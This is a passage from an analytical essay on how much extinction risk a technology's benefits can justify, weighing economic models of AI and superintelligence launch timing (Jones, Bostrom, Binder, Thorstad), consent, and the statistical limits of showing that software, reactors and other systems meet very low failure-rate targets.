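and the high one, using 0.5 in place of each 0.1, is 0.005 a year. The risk per century is then between 2 and 39 percent. Because this covers only one path to war, Hellman thinks the total risk is higher, on the order of 1 percent a year.

Hellman's numbers are easy to criticize. By the usual statistical methods, three events in 50 years are compatible with any true rate from about 1 to 18 percent a year. The other factors are judgements, and people who lived through the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about them. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy later wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation over Cuba might have been as large as 1 in 100, far below Kennedy's odds. Using Bundy's figure would cut Hellman's low estimate to 0.00002 a year. In a published exchange with Hellman in 2021, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf agreed that the danger was serious but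 doubted that anyone could put a sound number on it.

The matter can't be settled from the historical record either. More than one country has had nuclear weapons since 1949. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through the 77 years since then without a nuclear war would be 46 percent, and at Hellman's low estimate it would be 98 percent. His method shows which steps matter, and readers can change any factor they disagree with and recalculate. But his result is better evidence that the risk isn't negligible than that it is 1 percent.

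A full-scale nuclear war also might not cause extinction. If only one such war in 1,000 ended the human species, Hellman's range for this single path would give an extinction risk of between 2 in 10 million and 5 in a million a year. Even the lower figure is 200 times the limit in the asteroid test, a limit some physicists thought too lenient for a collider.

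## Can a technology's benefits justify a higher risk of extinction?

Most of the limits in the last section ignore what people get in return for the risk. Kent's limit for a collider would be the same if the collider could cure cancer. Instead of a fixed limit, a regulator could use a cost-benefit test, under which a one-off risk δ of losing everything is acceptable if

(1 − δ) × value of the future with the technology > value of the future without it.

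The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the future's value without the technology to its value with it. A technology that made the future 20 percent better would justify a risk of up to 1 in 6, and one that made it 0.01 percent better would justify a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the choice between using a technology that could end civilisation and living with the problems it would have solved. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) compares this choice to an offer of a million dollars for playing one round of Russian roulette. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and ill might accept if the money would pay for a cure. By the formula above, a round is worth playing only if winning would make the rest of your life at least 20 percent better.

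One of Baum's examples is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep spraying. If a war or pandemic stopped them, temperatures would rise quickly while the survivors were struggling to recover, and Baum thinks this double catastrophe might cause extinction. But unchecked warming could make parts of the world too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. Whether to spray therefore depends on how bad the world would be without spraying, which a fixed limit on risk doesn't account for.

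### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) quantifies the same choice for AI. He asks how long people should run AI if it raises consumption per person at a rate g but carries an extinction risk of δ a year while it runs. In his model, people who survive until they switch it off keep the higher consumption forever.

The answer depends on how much good extra consumption does. Jones uses a standard formula for utility, the benefit a person gets from consuming an amount c in a year:

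u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than death. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never rise above ū.

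Jones defines v(c) as the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. US policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6 today, and Jones chooses ū to match. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase.

Running the AI for one more year costs δ × v(c) and gains g, both measured as a share of consumption. People should therefore keep going until

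v(c) = g ÷ δ.

Population size and the discount rate multiply both the benefit and the expected loss, so they cancel out. If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent, people should stop using the technology when v(c), the value of a year of life, reaches ten years' consumption. With γ at 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, where c is 1 today, so consumption has to reach e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

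| Curvature γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, g ÷ δ would be 5, which is below today's value of 6. People should then never switch the AI on, whichever of the three curvatures is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but with γ at 1, going from the lower figure to the higher one reduces the acceptable total risk from one in three to zero.

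People who consume less would also accept a higher risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should want to start if the yearly risk is below 4 percent. The limit is 1.7 percent for someone who consumes the average amount and 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice the average.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second version of the model, people take the whole risk once, when they switch the AI on, and growth follows over time. The results for 10 percent growth are much like those of the first version. Jones also tries an extreme case in which AI delivers infinite consumption at once.

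| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

(Each figure is the highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting.)

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent, because utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7. If utility would otherwise stay at 6 forever, an immediate rise to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

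Longer lives change the result much more. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The second hundred years are worth about as much as the first, while extra money is worth less the more a person already has. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if AI added nothing to growth. Jones (2025) argues in a set of slides that only a person's total risk of dying matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

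That is true for one person, but it means the model gives extinction no weight beyond the individual deaths. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these cases differently and that this could lead to stricter limits. The reasons for treating irreversible failures separately all apply here, including the loss of later generations and of any chance to learn.

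Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects in different versions of the model. It lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2 and lives don't get longer, but raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent when they do. Part of the reason for the increase is that the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. Jones says the constant birth rate isn't important, and gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year. In that example, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50 percent, which is still very high but well below 91 percent.

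The model also leaves out the option of waiting while engineers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's work. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing first was best in some cases.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

People can also use the value of a life to decide how much to spend on safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If that risk will arise over the next two decades, spending 5 percent of a country's total output (GDP) each year to reduce it could be justified, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

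Spending that removed only half of the risk would be worth half as much as spending that removed all of it. In most of the cases Jones models, a country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

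This calculation is useful even when the risk is below a regulator's limit. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion to the whole country. If a developer could remove that risk for $1 billion, the country would gain by paying. HSE applies the same reasoning to tolerable risks.

### When high risk makes safety less valuable

Jones asks what people should accept in return for growth. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines how much the future is worth to begin with, using a simple model from Ord. Each century has the same value v, and in each century there is the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives it, so the expected value of the future is

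v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing any later risk. That removes fr of risk. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

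fr × v/r = fv.

The result does not depend on the risk r. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

Pessimism about risk lowers the value of an absolute cut of a given size. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable doesn't do much to strengthen the pessimist's case for safety either. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20 percent, but nearly 50,000v when it is 0.2 percent.

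A lasting reduction can be worth far more. If we cut the risk by a fraction f in every century, the gain is

f ÷ (1 − f) × v/r,

which has no upper limit. At 20 percent risk, a permanent cut of 10 percent is worth just 0.56v, and a permanent cut of 90 percent is worth 45v. A cut of 99.9 percent would be worth nearly 5,000v. But this requires the control over distant centuries that Thorstad doubts we have.

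The conclusion also reverses if humanity is in a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for a while and then falls much lower by itself. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (it never falls) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
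| 1% | 2v | 0.9v | 0.13v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 82v | 3v |

In the best case, the cut in extinction risk is worth 2,000 times more than if the risk never falls. It is worth that much only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe, because humanity would have only about a 1 percent chance of reaching safety after 20 centuries with a 20 percent risk of extinction in each. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk now also makes safety work more valuable, as most people would expect.

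In Thorstad's model, a dangerous world can also justify riskier technologies, because danger lowers the expected value of the future. Suppose a technology carries an immediate risk of extinction and offers a one-time benefit worth a tenth of v, the value of one century. Dividing the benefit by the value of the future gives an acceptable risk of about 2.5 percent if the future is worth 4v, and 0.01 percent if it is worth 999v. This reasoning has the same weakness as the asteroid test, because it treats existing danger as a reason to accept more. If the technology instead makes every later century 10 percent better, the acceptable risk is about 9 percent however long the future is, because the benefit and the loss both grow with it.

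### Does faster growth shorten the danger?

Jones assumes that people have to choose between growth and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that this trade-off usually doesn't exist for anyone who cares about long-term survival, because faster technological progress gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity needs 200 years to pass through a dangerous level of technology, at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and is then safe. Its chance of surviving is 82 percent. If it develops twice as fast, it spends 100 years in danger and its chance of surviving rises to 90 percent. Stopping development at the dangerous level would be the worst choice, because the risk would stay at 0.1 percent a year forever and humanity would eventually go extinct.

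If no safe level exists, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that going faster can't lower the chance of surviving for ever. But it can still shorten humanity's expected lifespan. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year for 200 years and then rises permanently to 1 percent, the expected lifespan is 263 years. If humanity reaches the more dangerous technology in 100 years instead, the expected lifespan falls to 186 years. Anyone with a target for expected lifespan would therefore still care about speed.

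Their second model gives a reason to expect safety later. A society with technology at level A chooses a fraction x of its maximum consumption, and gives up the rest to reduce the risk. The yearly risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where β is larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, a society whose technology has improved a hundredfold can choose x = 0.05 instead of 1. It then consumes five times as much as before while facing a quarter of the risk. Richer people also value extra consumption less and their lives more, as in Jones's model, so they should be more willing to pay for safety. If utility is curved enough, the risk rises at first and then falls quickly enough for humanity to have some chance of lasting for ever.

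This is a better reason to expect a time of perils than hope alone, but it assumes that money can buy safety and that a rich society can afford it. It also assumes that someone can decide for everyone. Competing companies or countries may each spend too little on safety, however rich they become.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which faster growth is disastrous. Suppose the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. Technology raises the risk, while institutions lower it at a pace that depends only on time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and that chance is zero.

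The effect of speed therefore depends mainly on whether safety measures speed up along with the dangers. Moving faster may help if people develop better vaccines as quickly as they develop ways to engineer viruses, but it may not if AI speeds up the engineering while treaties and inspections take as long as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their first result covers only a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the risk, and that speeding up only the protective technologies may well do more good.

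A different kind of danger comes from developing a technology. With a fixed set of experiments, as in the small version of Bostrom's urn, going faster doesn't change the total risk. But speeding up can raise the total if it makes each experiment more dangerous, for example because developers skip tests. Releasing a new AI system might involve both kinds of danger, one from the first release and another that lasts as long as people run the system.

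### Bostrom on risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now. He rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because without a drastic change in medicine everyone now alive will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

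He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cure ageing. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33 percent. A discount rate of 3 percent a year also matters a great deal. By Bostrom's formulas, it lowers the 97 percent threshold to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

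These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk each year, people have a reason to wait, although some will die before the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By then the risk is about 19 percent. Another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year and lose their chance of a very long life.

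The launch risk of 19 percent is the same for any higher starting risk. It depends on how fast research makes the technology safer.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

By this arithmetic, the acceptable risk is highest when safety research is failing, because waiting then does little to make the technology safer. That would be a perverse rule for a regulator, since a developer could justify a more dangerous launch by showing that its safety team had made no progress.

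Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system and can test it. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, let faster computers accumulate until a sudden jump became possible, or turn into a permanent ban. He doesn't think his models on their own support any particular policy.

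*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew some hostile replies. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations. In the paper's online discussion, a critic expects people to quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed, although the calculation behind it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The critic adds that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that years of life don't capture either wish. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the paper's view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

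Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die, which creates another problem. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would then pass his first test, because the remaining 4 percent would live 1,400 years each, an average of 56 years per person alive today. Hardly anyone would consider such a launch worthwhile. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, and he discusses who gains and loses, but the 97 percent figure accounts for neither.

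### What each view implies for a target

We can compare these views by applying them to one decision. Suppose switching on a technology carries a one-off risk of extinction, which falls by a tenth for each year engineers work on it first. If the technology succeeds, it ends whatever danger people would otherwise face. How low should the risk be before people switch the technology on?

The concern about delaying AGI is ordinary deaths in the meantime if only existing people count, or the chance that another disaster ends humanity first if all future people count equally. For the second case, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people should wait until another year's work would raise the chance of success by a proportion no larger than the yearly extinction risk from other causes.

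| Who counts | Cost of a year's delay | Risk at which to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | About 2.5% of them die | 19% |
| People alive now, discounting at 3% a year | The same deaths, and later benefits count for less | 15% |
| All future people equally, other extinction risk 0.1% a year | A 0.1% chance of losing the future | 0.9% |
| All future people equally, other extinction risk 0.01% a year | A 0.01% chance of losing the future | 0.09% |

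Counting future people makes the limit about 20 to 200 times stricter in this example. The limit is still far looser than Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year, because the example assumes that refusing the technology for ever would also lead to extinction. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The result depends on the technology ending the other dangers, a benefit its developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

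If the technology makes life better without making it safer, the discount rate matters much more. Suppose it would double the value of every later year. A planner who discounts at 3 percent a year would go ahead at an extinction risk of about 11 percent, even though the calculation includes future generations. A planner who gives all years equal weight and expects humanity to last another 10,000 years would wait until the risk was about 0.05 percent. If that planner expected humanity to last a million years, the figure would be 0.0005 percent, or 5 in a million. The second planner values the benefit just as much as the first, but loses very little by receiving it a few decades later.

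A cost-benefit test can therefore support a one-off limit anywhere from a few in a million to nearly 100 percent, depending on whose lives count and what the technology would do. A fixed limit still depends on these choices but leaves them unstated. However, it is much harder to manipulate, since a developer can't loosen it by promising larger benefits.

### Consent

Nobody could opt out of a technology that might kill everyone, whereas a heart patient can refuse an operation. People who would gain little from the technology or would never take such a gamble would run the same risk as those who wanted it.

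Requiring everyone to agree can't work, because any one person could then stop any technology. Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients who might have been cured. But nobody has killed a person who dies of old age during a delay, and many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save.

Existing people also have conflicting interests. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. If we apply his formula to individuals and assume the risk falls by a tenth each year, a person with 15 years left to live should want to launch at a risk of 38 percent, while a person with 60 years left should wait until it is 13 percent. Binder's finding that selfish people should accept more risk than humanity as a whole has the same cause, so it matters who makes the decision. An elderly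 head of a company or government could sincerely believe a launch was worth the risk when it served only their own interests.

Economists often approve a project if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. For a risk of extinction, the winners would have to pay in advance. Jones values a 1 percent risk at more than a year's output per person, so a developer buying everyone's agreement at that rate would need more than a year of the world's output. Some people would refuse at any price. Children couldn't validly agree, and nobody can ask the people who would never be born.

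Regulators don't get individual consent from everyone who lives near a chemical plant either. Instead, HSE sets an upper limit on each person's risk and weighs costs and benefits only below that limit. A 19 percent chance of death from a single launch is 1,900 times the yearly limit for a member of the public, and everyone would bear that risk, including those who refused it.

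## Can anyone show that a technology meets such a target?

A limit on risk is useful only if somebody can tell whether a technology meets it. Engineers can run the technology and count its failures, calculate the risk from the reliability of its parts, or look for natural events that resemble what it does. These methods work much better for a risk of 1 in 1,000 than for the far smaller risks that most limits on extinction risk would allow.

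### How long would a test take?

Suppose a machine has run for t hours without failing. If its failure rate were p per hour, its chance of doing so would have been e^(−pt). Once this chance falls to 5 percent, engineers say they have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, because a machine with a rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. Solving e^(−pt) = 0.05 gives pt = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the test has to last

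t ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Limit | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per demand | 3,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per year | 300 million years |

For 99 percent confidence, a test without failures has to last 4.6 ÷ p hours, instead of the 3 ÷ p needed for 95 percent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that has to handle 4,602 demands without failing to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99 percent confidence. If a machine fails once during its test, 95 percent confidence takes 4.7 ÷ p hours.

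Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. In a set of slides, Strigini (2021) cites a calculation for self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more than about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By then the company would have changed the software many times, and somebody would have to decide how much of the earlier driving still counted as evidence. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have found ways to use evidence from before a change, but some of these assume that the change was an improvement.

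For a technology that could end civilisation, the test is itself dangerous. If the true failure rate equals the limit p, a test of length 3 ÷ p has a 95 percent chance of producing the failure. Even if the technology is ten times safer than the limit, that chance is 26 percent. Testing more copies at once makes the test shorter but no safer. Nobody could run such a test except on a simulation or a harmless smaller version.

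### The limits of software testing

Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design, not because it wears out, and testers can't try every input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One such computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If testers ran 10,000 at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli say that testers can rarely afford more than ten computers.

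They also examine whether fixing bugs as they appear would shorten the testing. In one experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

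Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later bug is therefore harder to find, and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so a cautious tester needs a long failure-free run after every repair.

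Littlewood and Strigini then conclude that someone who begins with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. (The same mathematics produces the Lindy effect.) To justify expecting a median of a billion more hours, this person must already have seen the program run for a billion hours without failing. Anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then claims a median of a million more must have believed something close to that before the test began.

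Such a belief would need other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini find that the usual kinds add less than people hope. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all met their targets, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't. A mathematical proof that a program is correct may contain a mistake, and it applies only to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Bridge builders can allow for such gaps by making a bridge stronger than their calculations require, but programmers have no clear equivalent.

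The two researchers found in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), that their basic message still held. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but confidence then depended on whether the testing equipment worked and could detect a wrong answer. They also denied ever proposing one numerical limit for all software. A few lines of code that shut down a reactor are much easier to check than a national air traffic control system.

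### Making cautious use of partial beliefs

British engineers faced this problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The main computerised protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. As Bishop and colleagues recounted in 2011, regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because they could rely more on a simpler backup system that used no software. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

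Bishop and others have since developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Hardly anyone can give so many probabilities with confidence, so in the conservative method the assessor gives only a few and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

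*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 80 percent sure that a system has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on each use. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the worst-case chance of an accident on the next use is about 1 in 10,000. This worst case assumes that, if the assessor is wrong, the true accident rate is close to 1 in 1,000. A system with a much higher rate would probably have had an accident already, and one with a much lower rate would be less dangerous. After 10,000 safe uses, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 54,000, but no amount of safe use can bring it below the assessor's original 1 in 100,000.

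In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a more general version, in which the assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges. They warn that beliefs that are conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. The calculation assumes that the result of one use doesn't affect the chance of failure on the next, and they cite earlier work in which even small departures from this assumption made a significant difference.

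### Calculating the risk from the parts

Engineers can also test each part of a system and combine the results. Suppose a protection system has three channels, any one of which can prevent an accident, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion demands. Engineers could test each channel with about 3,000 demands, whereas testing the whole system would take about 3 billion.

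As with aircraft controls, this multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1 percent of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables every channel. That cause alone will disable the system once in 100,000 demands, however many channels it has.

| Number of channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 1% from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
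| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

The second channel makes the system about 91 times safer, the third helps slightly and the fourth does almost nothing. To get close to one in a billion, engineers would have to show that common causes account for only about one failure in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take as long as testing the whole system.

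Some manufacturers apply redundancy to software by having separate teams write the same program, then letting the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours. The manufacturer could run the system for 100 years and have a 92 percent chance of never seeing this. It would then believe that the system was over 300 times safer than it was.

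Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions can fail together even when the teams make no mistakes in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 1 in a million inputs. Instead, both fail on 1 in 10,000, because whenever one fails, the other is also facing a hard input. A second version is still worth having, but it makes failure only 10 times rarer, rather than 1,000 times.

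A very simple backup may do better, because it might have no design faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup contains any fault, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) encourage engineers to collect evidence that a program has no faults. They argue that careful programming is better evidence of this than of a particular failure rate.

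### Predicted and actual failure rates

The space shuttle's loss rate was much closer to the estimate of NASA's engineers than to that of its managers. The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were destroyed, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, which is about one loss in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been correct, compared with 39 percent under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

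The two losses had different causes, so redesigning the booster seals after *Challenger* did not address the insulating foam that later damaged *Columbia*'s wing. The shuttle's record is more than enough to reject a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, but even a perfect record could not have confirmed that figure, because the rule of three requires 300,000 flights without a loss.

The nuclear industry's record is closer to its target. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the usual limit of 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per reactor-year, we would expect about two in that time. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. When the expected number is two, the chance of three or more is 32 percent, so the record is consistent with the limit. The record would look worse if we included smaller accidents in which only a little fuel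 melted.

At Fukushima, however, one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. If each had an independent risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, the chance of core damage in those three in the same year would have been one in a trillion. The record is also too short to confirm much lower figures for newer designs. To show a rate below 10⁻⁵, the world's 440 or so reactors would have to run for about 680 years without core damage.

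### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

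where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The report provides only P(X | A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had given one in a trillion instead, the total would hardly have changed, because almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

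When the reported probability is one in a billion, the true figure could be far higher but can't be much lower in absolute terms. So although a flawed argument might also exaggerate the danger, errors that understate it matter more.

Serious mistakes are fairly common in science. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, and researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Ord and colleagues estimate from hospital studies that 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong, and they cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results.

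The model can also be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of its ingredients, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity heats it from within. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99.9 percent chance of being good enough, there is still a 0.3 percent chance that at least one isn't.

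These error rates are only a rough guide. Many mistakes don't affect a paper's conclusion, and people assessing a danger to the whole world should be more careful than staff in a busy hospital. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because a flaw only removes one reason for thinking the technology safe, and people may have others.

Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so wouldn't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They accept that their argument may be flawed. But even if there were a 90 percent chance that we should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the overall estimate would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher than the report's.

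In their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues use the same structure for ordinary certified systems. Suppose a regulator is 99 percent sure that a new aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and thinks the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The regulator can then safely conclude only that the risk is below about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Bishop and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments were badly wrong.

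They recommend preparing fallback claims. If the regulator is also 90 percent sure that the risk is below one in a million even if the first claim is wrong, the bound falls to about one in a million. Evidence for this weaker claim is far more useful than evidence that strengthens the first claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. Critics feared the collider might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed.

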